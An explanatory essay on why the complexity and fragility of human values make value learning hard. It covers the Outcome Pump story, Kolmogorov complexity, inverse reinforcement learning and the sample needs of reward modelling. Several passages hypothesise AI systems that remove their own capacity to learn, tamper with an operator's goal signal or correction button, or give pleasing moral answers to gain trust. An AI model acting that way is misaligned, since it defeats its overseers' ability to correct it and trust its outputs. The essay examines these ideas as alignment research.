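# How the complexity and coherence of human values affects the difficulty of value learning

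## The argument that complex values are hard to learn

Value learning is the attempt to make a machine infer people's values from evidence, such as their choices and judgements, instead of having programmers write those values down. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have argued since the 2000s that this is hard because human values are complex. An adequate description of them would be very long, and a small mistake in it could be disastrous. The argument also implicitly assumes that people have a coherent and stable set of values for a machine to learn.

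A much-cited illustration comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the story, a person in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and their aged mother is inside. The person has an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a specified outcome occurs. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, lets the scanners match it to her whole body, and sets the device to make outcomes more probable the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, but it also makes any future in which someone presses that button extremely improbable, and a falling beam kills the user first.

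If the user rules out explosions in advance, the mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. The user wanted her alive, unburned, and preferably not traumatized by the rescue. They would accept the family dog's death to save her, but would rather avoid it. Their answer might change if she had eighteen months to live anyway. Each patch to the wish records one more such judgement, and the patches have no obvious end. Yudkowsky concluded that a person's judgements have a finite description, but not necessarily a small one, and that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

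In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI, and said he had not meant that a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) would fail to understand or predict human values. He meant that a great deal of information has to get into what such a machine *wants*. Some retellings blurred this distinction. *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular version from 2012, advises readers to picture an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump rather than a super-butler, because a mind that did not evolve alongside ours would lack our common sense. That claim is about what the machine knows, which is partly why people still dispute how the competence of language models affects the argument.

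### Utility, reward and learning from behaviour

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can weigh each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results, which gives the action's expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, and $U$ is the utility function. Suppose a safe rescue has a utility of 100, a rescue with bad burns 60, and death 0. A plan with a 70% chance of a safe rescue and a 30% chance of death scores 70, narrowly beating a plan that is certain to rescue the mother with bad burns, which scores 60. The setting on the Outcome Pump also works as a utility function, but it depends only on distance.

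A reward function is more local. It gives a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to get a large total over time. A cleaning robot might get +1 for each piece of dirt it picks up and −0.1 for each unit of energy it uses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function and training finds behaviour that collects a lot of reward.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced to machine learning in 2000, the learner observes an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function that the agent is pursuing. If a woman walks past the nearest café every morning to reach one three streets away, an IRL system looks for rewards that would explain her choice. She might prefer the coffee there, enjoy the walk, or want to avoid someone who works at the nearest café. The system also needs some assumption about how people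 turn what they value into what they do, since she might take the same walk because she is lost.

IRL is one method of value learning, and the wider problem does not depend on it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asked how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and then acts as its operators intended. An early formal answer came from Daniel Dewey in 2011. As Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, recounts it, Dewey proposed that the machine should stay uncertain over many candidate utility functions and choose the action that does best on a weighted average of them. Written out:

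$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid E) \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U_i(o)$$

The term $P(U_i \mid E)$ is the probability the machine assigns to $U_i$ being the right utility function, given its evidence $E$ about people. The machine weights each utility function by this probability, so new evidence can change what it does. Sotala thought this approach was a reasonable start but very general, because it gives no criterion for telling whether a candidate utility function is correct.

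### Predicting, specifying and motivating

People who argue about whether machines can "learn human values" often have different tasks in mind, and it is easy to slide between them.

One task is prediction, in which the system forecasts what a person would think of a described outcome. Another is value specification, which means obtaining a function that judges outcomes as people would and that a planning system can use to compare actions. The third is motivation, which concerns what the system acts to bring about, regardless of what it can predict or describe.

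Even if a system predicts people well, its designer still has to extract a specification of their values from it. Soares allowed that a system with a refined enough model of people might already contain the information needed to work out that they care more about whether happy-looking figures have brains than about the breezes nearby. He sketched one way to get at that information, in which the designer labels part of the system's world model as "the operator" and writes rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it. But those rules have to keep working as the system learns and its world model changes. The model may at first represent the operator as a simple reward function and later as a shifting arrangement of cells and atoms.

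The same problem arises with a simpler goal. Programmers might want a system to produce diamond, and label their training data by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the system then develops a nuclear physics in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If its scoring rule requires "atoms" to be basic objects, the system may detect no carbon anywhere and rate nearly all futures the same. The specification then fails even though the system's improved physics has made its predictions better.

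Soares used contraception to illustrate the gap between knowing what a designer intended and wanting the same thing. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Similarly, he argued, designers can't rely on a machine to adopt human intentions just because it can work them out. He also described how a learning system might stop itself from learning more. Suppose it currently gives high ratings to futures full of cheap robots that mimic happiness, and can foresee that more training data would lower those ratings. Removing the part of itself that learns from the data is then a good action by its current ratings. Such a system lacks corrigibility, which is a readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.

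MIRI's research plan kept some of these tasks apart. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein put "Value Specification" in a separate section from the design of reliable agents and of agents that tolerate their designers' errors. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala instead combines learning and motivation, describing value-learning AIs as systems that learn human values and then try to act according to them.

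### The argument, premise by premise

The early writers made the argument in pieces and with varying emphasis. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Human values contain a lot of information. An adequate description of them is long, and no clever restatement makes it short.
2. Small errors are costly under strong optimization. If a powerful system pursues values that are slightly wrong, the result is worth little by the standard of the right ones.
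3. There is a coherent and stable target. People's preferences fit together well enough for one utility function to represent them, and people would keep those values after learning more and thinking longer.
4. The available evidence does not fix that target. Labels, choices and stated judgements leave several different sets of values standing.
5. So it is hard to build a machine that learns human values and satisfies them.

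The claim about information follows directly from the burning building example. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky restates it in terms of description length, saying that an AI that had to do right without observing people any further would need a large amount of data in its preferences. The claim about errors is usually called fragility. Soares gives the example of a system with too little respect for freedom, a fault along one dimension that could destroy nearly all of the available value. He assumes the thesis is true and says that defending it is outside the scope of his paper.

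Researchers seldom state the assumption that the target is coherent, because it is built into their methods. Searching for *the* reward function behind a person's behaviour presupposes that there is one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes related views, including that rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility and that a system aligned to one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. It gives IRL as an example of an approach that assumes at least two of these views. Not all early writers assumed a coherent target. Soares called human preferences "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory", and Sotala argued that the standard concept of preference was not good enough to define human values.

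Yudkowsky worried that labelled examples may not contain the distinctions that matter. Soares gave the example of a training set in which real happy people are rated high and real cases of pointless suffering are rated low. Every label is correct, but a learner could still conclude that value lies in human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness, because the set doesn't include an animatronic doll with a low rating. The programmers leave out the doll because common sense makes its worthlessness seem too obvious to mention.

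The amount of information in human values and the gaps in the evidence both affect how hard values are to learn. If values take a long description, a learner needs a lot of evidence, and if the evidence has gaps, more of the same kind may not help. Fragility concerns what happens when a machine acts on the values it has learned. Values that are 95% right might be easy to learn, but if values are fragile, giving that version to a powerful optimizer would still be dangerous. Fragility therefore affects learning indirectly, by raising the accuracy that a learner has to reach. All of these premises assume that there is a target, since a machine can only be "slightly wrong" about values if something counts as being right about them. If that assumption fails, the argument doesn't clearly get weaker or stronger. Learning might be harder, because the evidence points in several directions at once,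 or the demand for precision might stop making sense.

The argument also leaves out motivation. A machine satisfies human values only if it acts on what it has learned, and the premises neither guarantee that it will nor give a reason why it won't. Someone could therefore reject every premise and still think alignment is very hard.

### From hand-coding to learning

Much of the early argument came in replies to particular proposals. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a fairly simple machine to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using the result as the basic emotional values of a more intelligent system. Yudkowsky objected, in *Magical Categories* (2008) and elsewhere, that a powerful system built this way would fill the world with whatever set off the recognizer most easily, such as tiny smiling faces. According to Soares, Hibbard acknowledged the flaw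 in 2012. Because Hibbard's recognizer was learned, the dispute already covered learned standards that are frozen early and then pursued with great power, as well as rules that programmers write by hand.

Yudkowsky brought the argument to an academic conference on artificial general intelligence in 2011. The paper circulated as *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, and a six-page version appeared in the proceedings as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for the problem of ensuring that a self-improving and eventually superintelligent system leads to a good outcome. In the paper's abstract, Yudkowsky calls the problem solvable, though not simply or trivially, and recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a basis for later refinement.

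The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same difficulties in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Soares built on directly. Soares took from it the term "perverse instantiation", for a solution that meets the stated goal in a way the people who set it would hate, and the point that designers must deliberately build a system to pursue human intentions. He also adopted "indirect normativity", the idea of giving a machine a way to work out what it ought to value when its operators do not know.

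Soares's paper came out in January 2015. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced it as the last of six reports on the institute's research agenda, and a workshop accepted a revised version in 2016, the date later writers often give. Soares argued first that people can't specify valuable goals directly, partly because they can't foresee the solutions that a strong search will find. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial, which no one had foreseen, and made a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

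He still thought the problem might be solvable. Nobody can write out by hand a rule that recognizes cats in video, he observed, but people can train a system that does, and the same indirect approach might work for values. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* also concludes that programmers can't hand-code complex values, so a machine has to learn them or work out what its operators mean. Showing that machines can learn things no one could write down therefore doesn't refute these arguments, because they already rely on that possibility.

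They doubted that anyone knew how to set up the learning. Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, a page from a site that explained alignment ideas, distinguishes the complexity of human values from the length of the shortest program that would get an advanced AI to learn them. All the information specifying human values must in some sense already be inside human brains, so a program that reads it off could be far shorter than the values are. The page's central claim is that nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory program of this kind.

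## Complexity: how much information human values contain

Claiming that human values are complex requires some measure of complexity. Yudkowsky uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. For a string of symbols $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $p$ ranges over programs and $U$ is the machine that runs them. A 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times generates a string of 1,000 alternating 0s and 1s, as Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*. The shortest program for a record of 1,000 coin tosses, however, is almost always about as long as the record itself.

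The definition also works for functions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) represents a person's values as a function $V(o)$, which gives a value to each outcome $o$ the person cares about. $K(V)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes this function, and the complexity thesis is that $K(V)$ is large.

Program length depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem, which *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) sets out formally, implies that switching between general-purpose languages changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed amount. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats this property as the reason Kolmogorov complexity is such a good universal measure. However, the fixed amount can be large. If a language had a single command that computes human values, $K(V)$ in that language would be a few characters, because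 the language itself would contain the information. The thesis therefore only makes sense for a language with no built-in knowledge of people.

There is also no general procedure for calculating $K$. Finding a working program proves that the complexity is at most that program's length, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists. So nobody can confirm the thesis by measuring the complexity of human values, and the case for it has to be indirect.

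Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Yudkowsky imagines a very simple machine, with perhaps 100 states, that re-runs entire evolutionary histories and discards a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one similar to humanity. If such a machine can exist, $K(V)$ is tiny. Yudkowsky rules it out because the computation would be unrealistically large and would mistreat the minds it created. He also asks only that a description achieve "enough of the possible value". He is therefore defending the thesis that no short description of values is both usable and good enough. This is a different claim from $K(V)$ being large, and more relevant to someone building a machine.

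### Frankena's list and "worthwhile happiness"

Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into parts. Intrinsic complexity is the claim that values contain many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce values to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction will happen to produce very good outcomes.

He starts his discussion of intrinsic complexity with the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, a just distribution of goods, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation.

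The list would be shorter if some items mattered only as means to others, for example if freedom mattered only because it makes people happier. Yudkowsky tests such proposals by asking what a powerful system would do if it cared only about the supposed end. A system with little power might give people slightly more freedom to make them slightly happier. A powerful one would look for something that produces happiness more efficiently than freedom does, and might end up with a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who thinks such a world would be missing something important cares about more than happiness.

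This test suggests that the list is hard to shorten, but a program containing a few dozen simple items would still be short. If the program were long, most of its length would have to come from defining each item. Yudkowsky claims that the list is "not encodable in one page of Python code", partly because many of its terms don't seem to have simple definitions that separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones.

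He illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several labelled datasets, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulated world. The programmer explains that people want their beliefs to be true and their relationships to be real. The AI then asks what makes a relationship good. Each question is needed because the earlier answers don't settle it.

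Yudkowsky calls this a "very bad example" that may still provide an important intuition. One problem is that the number of questions depends on what the listener already knows. A human listener would have rejected the first two suggestions without help. The conversation is decent evidence that a description of happiness from scratch would be long, but much weaker evidence that a learner with a good model of human life would need a long description.

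A description of values also has to cover how they trade off. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) considers someone buying an ordinary product, who might care about price, safety, beauty, reliability, sustainability and more. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, the buyer would struggle to put a number on elegance, or to say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. If the criteria simply add up, the description needs 24 weights. If each pair can also interact, it needs another 276 numbers.

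The weight a person gives each value can change which option they choose. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Petersen makes up scores for research, comfort and culture: 7, 8 and 4 for Harvard, and 5, 6 and 9 for Columbia. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Two people could agree on every score and still make different choices, so a list of what people value leaves out some of the information.

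Heylighen argues that a complete utility function is impossible to specify, because interacting variables produce more possible outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate. But this argument is mainly about computing time rather than how much information the function contains. Chess has far more possible games than anyone could examine, but the rules that determine who has won fit on a page.

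### Whether the counting argument applies to values

Yudkowsky's general reason to expect incompressibility is that most strings can't be compressed. He asks the reader to suppose that an exact specification takes 1,000 bytes, the same figure he uses to illustrate fragility. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of that length, since a byte is eight bits. There are fewer than $2^{7921}$ programs of 990 bytes or less, and each produces at most one string. So the share of 1,000-byte strings that any program can shorten by ten bytes is less than:

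$$\frac{2^{7921}}{2^{8000}} = 2^{-79}$$

That is about one in 600 billion trillion. Yudkowsky's figure of "fewer than 1 in 1024" is true but greatly understates his case, because one in 1,024 is roughly the rate for saving ten *bits*.

However, the calculation assumes that every string is equally likely, which isn't true of what evolution and culture produce. English prose makes up a tiny fraction of all possible strings of letters, and ordinary software compresses it easily. A counting argument about random strings would wrongly imply that prose is hard to compress, and it might be wrong about values too.

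Johnston and colleagues found that evolution favours simple structures in several systems. They treat genes as instructions for an algorithm that builds an organism. Typing at random in a programming language would produce any given short program far more often than any given long one, and random mutations should similarly produce structures with short descriptions more often. They tested this in simulations where shapes made of 16 blocks evolved and every such shape was equally fit. Of the roughly 13 million possible shapes, the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30% of those that spread through the whole population. They found a similar bias in natural protein complexes, in RNA and in a model of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast.

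This undermines the assumption that evolved things resemble random strings, but the evidence is only distantly related to human values. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the finding to biomorphs, computer-drawn creatures that Richard Dawkins designed as a simplified model of bodily development. Clear evidence from real developing organisms will be harder to get, because there is less data and the problems are less tractable. None of this work examines brains or cultures. Even with a bias towards simplicity, an evolved structure can be much simpler than most of the alternatives and still take megabytes to describe.

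Heylighen's account of where values come from still gives some reason to expect their description to be long. Animals have internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection, which he calls "vicarious selectors", following the psychologist Donald Campbell. A dislike of bitter tastes, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Reproductive success is a simple criterion, but selection for it gave animals many separate likes and dislikes, and there is no obvious reason why one short rule should generate them all.

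The counting argument adds little. Better evidence that human values can't be compressed comes from failed attempts to compress them, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure and Jürgen Schmidhuber's to reduce it to the compression of sensory information. Yudkowsky acknowledges that there is no single demonstration that every such proposal must fail. Still, philosophers have looked for a simple principle for centuries, and none of their candidates has won general acceptance.

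### What the genome can and cannot contain

If people inherit some of their values, the size of the genome puts a ceiling on the inherited part. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four possible bases, which takes two bits to record:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

The part of the genome that concerns values must be much smaller, since the genome also has to specify the liver and the immune system. But the calculation leaves out the cells that read the genome and the environment in which a child develops. The 750 megabytes is also only an upper limit, and as plain text it would fill more than a thousand books, so inborn values could still be far too long for anyone to write by hand.

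Some people think the inherited part is much shorter. One commenter in an online discussion among alignment researchers guessed that a person's values grow from fewer than 1,000 built-in components, and probably fewer than 100, each about as complex as a very fuzzy face detector. The commenter didn't derive the estimate from any data. At an illustrative ten kilobytes each, 1,000 components would take up ten megabytes, or about a seventy-fifth of the genome. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* expresses a similar view, that "human value formation is not that complex", in the context of shard theory. This approach to alignment studies how human values form and how developers might guide a similar process in AI.

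Both views describe what people start with, or the process that works on it. Adults also have values that depend on things no genome could anticipate, such as copyright. Sotala notes in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that people changed their conception of property when they invented copyright, and changed it again when aircraft made it matter who owns the sky above a field. An upper limit on the information in adult values would have to count a person's experience as well as their genes, and a lifetime of experience contains so much information that the limit would be of little use.

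Most experiences probably have little effect on what a person values, though, and cultures record much of what does matter. Heylighen argues that language models implicitly absorb human values along with knowledge, because they learn the statistical patterns of human-written text. The amount of information also depends on whose values the description has to cover. When a reader asked Sotala whether he meant one person's values or those of seven billion people, he replied that he meant roughly the values that the vast majority could agree on. Those would leave out many personal details, such as a parent's attachment to a particular child.

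### Short rules for finding long values

A short instruction can refer to something very long. Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realize whatever values a person has described inside an envelope. The goal takes one line to state, however long the description is. The machine doesn't know the contents at first, so it has to study the person and guess what they wrote.

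The same gap exists between what Arbital calls the object-level complexity of values, which is the length of the values themselves, and their meta-level complexity, which is the length of a program that would find them. Yudkowsky's thesis is about the object level, and his summary of it explicitly covers only solutions that are "simple and non-meta". According to Arbital, there is no strong reason to think that the program for finding values must be complex in an absolute sense. But nobody had a satisfactory program of this kind even for a narrow task, such as using nanotechnology to make one strawberry and then stopping, with minimal side effects.

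Suppose a very short rule is meant to let people choose a machine's goal. The machine will pursue one utility function, $U_1$, if a future signal from its operators is 1, and another, $U_2$, if the signal is 2. If $U_1$ is easier to satisfy, the machine has an incentive to tamper with the signal so that it reads 1. A button for reporting mistakes has similar problems, because people notice some mistakes too late, and some plans destroy the button or alter the people who would press it.

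Designers could instead try to have the machine learn the rule for finding values. But it might learn a rule like "something good has happened if the humans smile", which could work well during development and fail when the machine has more power. If the learned rule isn't compact and readable, its designers may be unable to detect such a flaw.

In one of the later proposals, Petersen suggests giving a machine several simple, concrete rewards and having it look for an overall goal that makes the most coherent sense of them. He calls such agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for blended goals. His model is evolution, which rewarded people separately for eating, having sex and caring for children, and so got enough of them to reproduce. But Petersen points out that people have found ways to get those rewards without reproducing, so a designer would have to do at least as well as natural selection.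 He describes what he has so far as only "the barest hint" of a high-level design.

Companies that train language models already use a short recipe of this general kind. They collect human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to score well on that model. The recipe is useful in practice, but it does not remove Arbital's objections, because the people who supply the judgements make mistakes and a capable system could influence them.

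### Complexity given a model of the world

$K(V)$ measures how long a description has to be for a machine that starts with no information about the world. If the machine already has a world model $W$, the relevant quantity is the conditional complexity $K(V \mid W)$, the length of the shortest program that computes $V$ when it can consult $W$. One way to compute values from scratch is to build the world model first and then use it, so:

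$$K(V) \leq K(W) + K(V \mid W) + c$$

The constant $c$ covers the code that joins the two steps. If most of the information in $V$ is about what things are, $K(V)$ can be very large while $K(V \mid W)$ is small. The Outcome Pump needed such elaborate instructions partly because it had no concept of a mother, an injury or a rescue. Someone who has those concepts would understand most of the wish from a request to get the user's mother out alive and unhurt.

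Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured something similar for ordinary tasks. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a language model's weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen level of performance $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

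Before any adaptation, the tested models correctly answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to raise the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 500 bytes substantially improved a smaller model's translations from English to French. The models needed programs of a little over a megabyte to reach their best performance at following instructions. These programs are all tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in the original training.

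These figures are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. They also depend heavily on the level of performance required. One small model, SmolLM3, reached its best maths score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After its developers gave it further training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, although that training included material for the same maths test. So a short program can produce the first large improvement, while further improvements can require a much longer one. If small errors in values do serious harm, the first improvement may not be enough. Maths answers can also be marked automatically, but there is no agreed test for scoring a description of human values.

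A short description can also be hard to find. There are about a trillion 40-bit strings, and a designer who needs a particular one has to know which it is. A good world model would represent what people value, what they claim to value, what they would approve of after being flattered, and what a typical internet commenter would endorse. A few extra bits might be enough to pick out the right one. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that recent evidence should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic about alignment. The dispute over his argument is partly about how much having those extra bits would help.

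### Whether values are a special case

Human values are hard to define, but so are faces, cats and chairs. Sotala discusses this objection in response to a 2014 paper by Richard Loosemore, which criticized the thought experiment of an AI that maximizes human pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that such an AI would have had to interpret thousands of ambiguous requests correctly before it could run the world. If it ignored so much context when asked to make people happy, it should also have failed when asked to write a sonnet or turn off the lights. Sotala agreed, writing that happiness is complicated and context-sensitive only in the way that concepts in general are.

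Katja Grace similarly argues in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* that a learned version of human values might be imperfect without omitting something as basic as consciousness. She draws an analogy with faces. A person who tries to write down what a face looks like might forget to mention nostrils. A modern machine-learning system makes mistakes too, but is unlikely to make that one.

Sotala still thought that values had high Kolmogorov complexity, but this worried him less than before, because learning algorithms seemed able to pick up complex concepts as a by-product of simple tasks. He retreated to the weaker thesis that values are harder to learn and internalize correctly than *most* other concepts. One possible reason is that people have information about each other that outside observation doesn't supply. He describes someone with very little emotional empathy who believed until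 a rather late age that crying was a deliberate strategy for getting sympathy. This person had been socially successful, even charming, despite misunderstanding why other people behaved as they did. Similarly, $W$ may lack some of the information needed to understand human values even when it predicts everyday behaviour well.

Yudkowsky thinks that factual reasoning has a simple core, while values contain a large number of independent parts. The core of factual reasoning is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to answer questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes are poisonous, and this gave them enough of that core to work out how planets move, which no hunter-gatherer needed to know. An AI that learns to answer a wide range of factual questions should therefore also do well on new ones. But an AI trained to do the right thing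 in three kinds of situation might do the wrong thing in a fourth. Yudkowsky would even be suspicious of a system that gave unexpectedly good moral answers, because it might have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

The contrast is strongest for a machine's goals. A false belief about snakes will eventually lead to a bad prediction, which gives the machine a reason to correct it. But a machine with the wrong goal can still predict the world well, so its observations give it no reason to change the goal. Its trainers can also put pressure on the goal by penalizing bad behaviour, but only in situations they test and understand.

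The contrast is much weaker for learning what *people* want. Whether people would rather have real friends or simulated ones is a factual question about people, and a machine can approach it with the same general methods it uses to learn about snakes and planets. This can work even if values have no simple core of their own, provided that people's preferences have left enough evidence and the question has an answer.

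## Learning cost: what more data settles and what it does not

How much evidence a learner needs depends partly on how much information it takes to specify the values. Suppose a machine learns by asking someone which of two outcomes they prefer. Each answer supplies at most one bit, because $n$ answers can distinguish at most $2^n$ candidate descriptions of the person's values. Yudkowsky's illustrative figure for an exact specification of values was 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. A learner with no prior information about those values would need at least 8,000 comparisons to identify them exactly.

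At one comparison a minute, one person could get through that many in only about 133 hours. If inherited values took up the full 750 megabytes that the genome allows, the same process would take more than 11,000 years without stopping.

In practice, most answers supply less than one bit. If the machine is already 99% sure what the person will say, the answer supplies about 0.08 bits on average. The machine also learns little from someone who misunderstands the question and guesses. A full ranking of seven options can supply more, up to 12.3 bits, because there are 5,040 ways to order them. Much longer lists probably wouldn't help, because people struggle to compare many things at once. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites a recommendation to stop at seven.

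### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn choices into a reward function is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the probability that a person picks $i$ over $j$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, the person picks each half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, they pick it 88% of the time. Adding ten to every score leaves these percentages the same, because they depend only on the gap between the scores.

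The model assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If someone picks soup over salad 73% of the time, we can use that percentage to estimate how much better they think the soup is. If they never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only how they rank the options. But people's errors may not follow the assumed pattern.

Developers train a reward model by finding the scores that make people's choices most probable. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model. People ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues showed that fitting the pairs converges on the right scores when the model's assumptions hold, although fitting whole rankings makes better use of large datasets.

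They also worked out how many comparisons the method needs. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, which the learner knows in advance:

$$r(s,a) = \theta_1 \phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d \phi_d(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation (such as a prompt), $a$ is the action (such as an answer), each $\phi$ is a feature, and each $\theta$ is the weight that the learner has to estimate. After $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

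$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \leq C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the distance between the estimated and true weights, and the subscript $\Sigma$ means it counts errors only in directions where the data vary. Apart from constants, the error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$ for 10 features and 1,000 comparisons, and also for 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons.

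Learning a reward with a hundred times as many features takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. In Heylighen's example of a buyer with 24 criteria, adding an interaction between every pair of criteria raises the number of weights from 24 to 300. The buyer would have to answer about 12.5 times as many questions, which is tedious but still possible.

Increasing accuracy tenfold takes as many comparisons as increasing the number of features a hundredfold. With only 10 features, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 also takes 100,000 comparisons. If small errors in values are disastrous, the accuracy a learner must reach may therefore matter more than the length of the description.

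Better algorithms can't remove this data requirement in general. Zhu and colleagues proved that for a family of problems of this kind, no method can guarantee that the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$. The constants can also be large, because when one option is far better than another, nearly everyone picks it, and we learn little from their choices about how much better it is. In the formula behind the upper bound, raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 870.

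The assumption that the learner already knows the features is strong. With a language model, developers usually get the features by removing the network's last layer and using what the remaining layers compute. The model has then already learned most of what it needs to represent honesty or kindness in its original training, and the comparisons only have to set the weights on the features. The complexity that affects how many comparisons are needed is therefore closer to $K(V \mid W)$ than to $K(V)$.

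### What structure saves

Any practical method has to assume some structure in how options resemble each other, because there are too many options to score separately. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that modern language models have vocabularies of at least 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and can read at least 2,048 tokens at once, which allows more than $10^{9000}$ different texts. The more structure a method assumes, the less data it needs.

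Their method assumes that people's preferences are different mixtures of the same ingredients. It learns a small set of $B$ base reward functions from many users' comparisons, and gives each user $i$ a list of weights $w_i$:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i,1}R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{i,B}R_B(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer. The method learns the base rewards from data, without anyone having to name them. One might favour detailed answers and another short ones. For a new user, the method keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only the weights.

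Shared structure can greatly reduce the number of values to estimate. Suppose 1,000 people each have a reward with 1,000 features. Learning each reward separately means estimating a million weights. If all the rewards are mixtures of the same 10 base rewards, the learner needs 10,000 numbers for the base rewards and 10,000 for the mixtures. A new user then adds 10 unknowns instead of 1,000, so by the rough rule above they need to answer only a hundredth as many questions.

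Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used the same idea and inferred a user's reward from 10 responses. In human evaluations, the personalized answers won 67% of comparisons against default answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is good evidence that a few responses can improve answers to everyday prompts, but much weaker evidence that the base rewards cover everything the users care about.

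If a new user cares about something that none of the base rewards measures, more answers from that user won't help while the base rewards stay fixed. Bose and colleagues also require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so the combined reward can't reflect a user's dislike of what one base reward favours unless another base reward favours the opposite.

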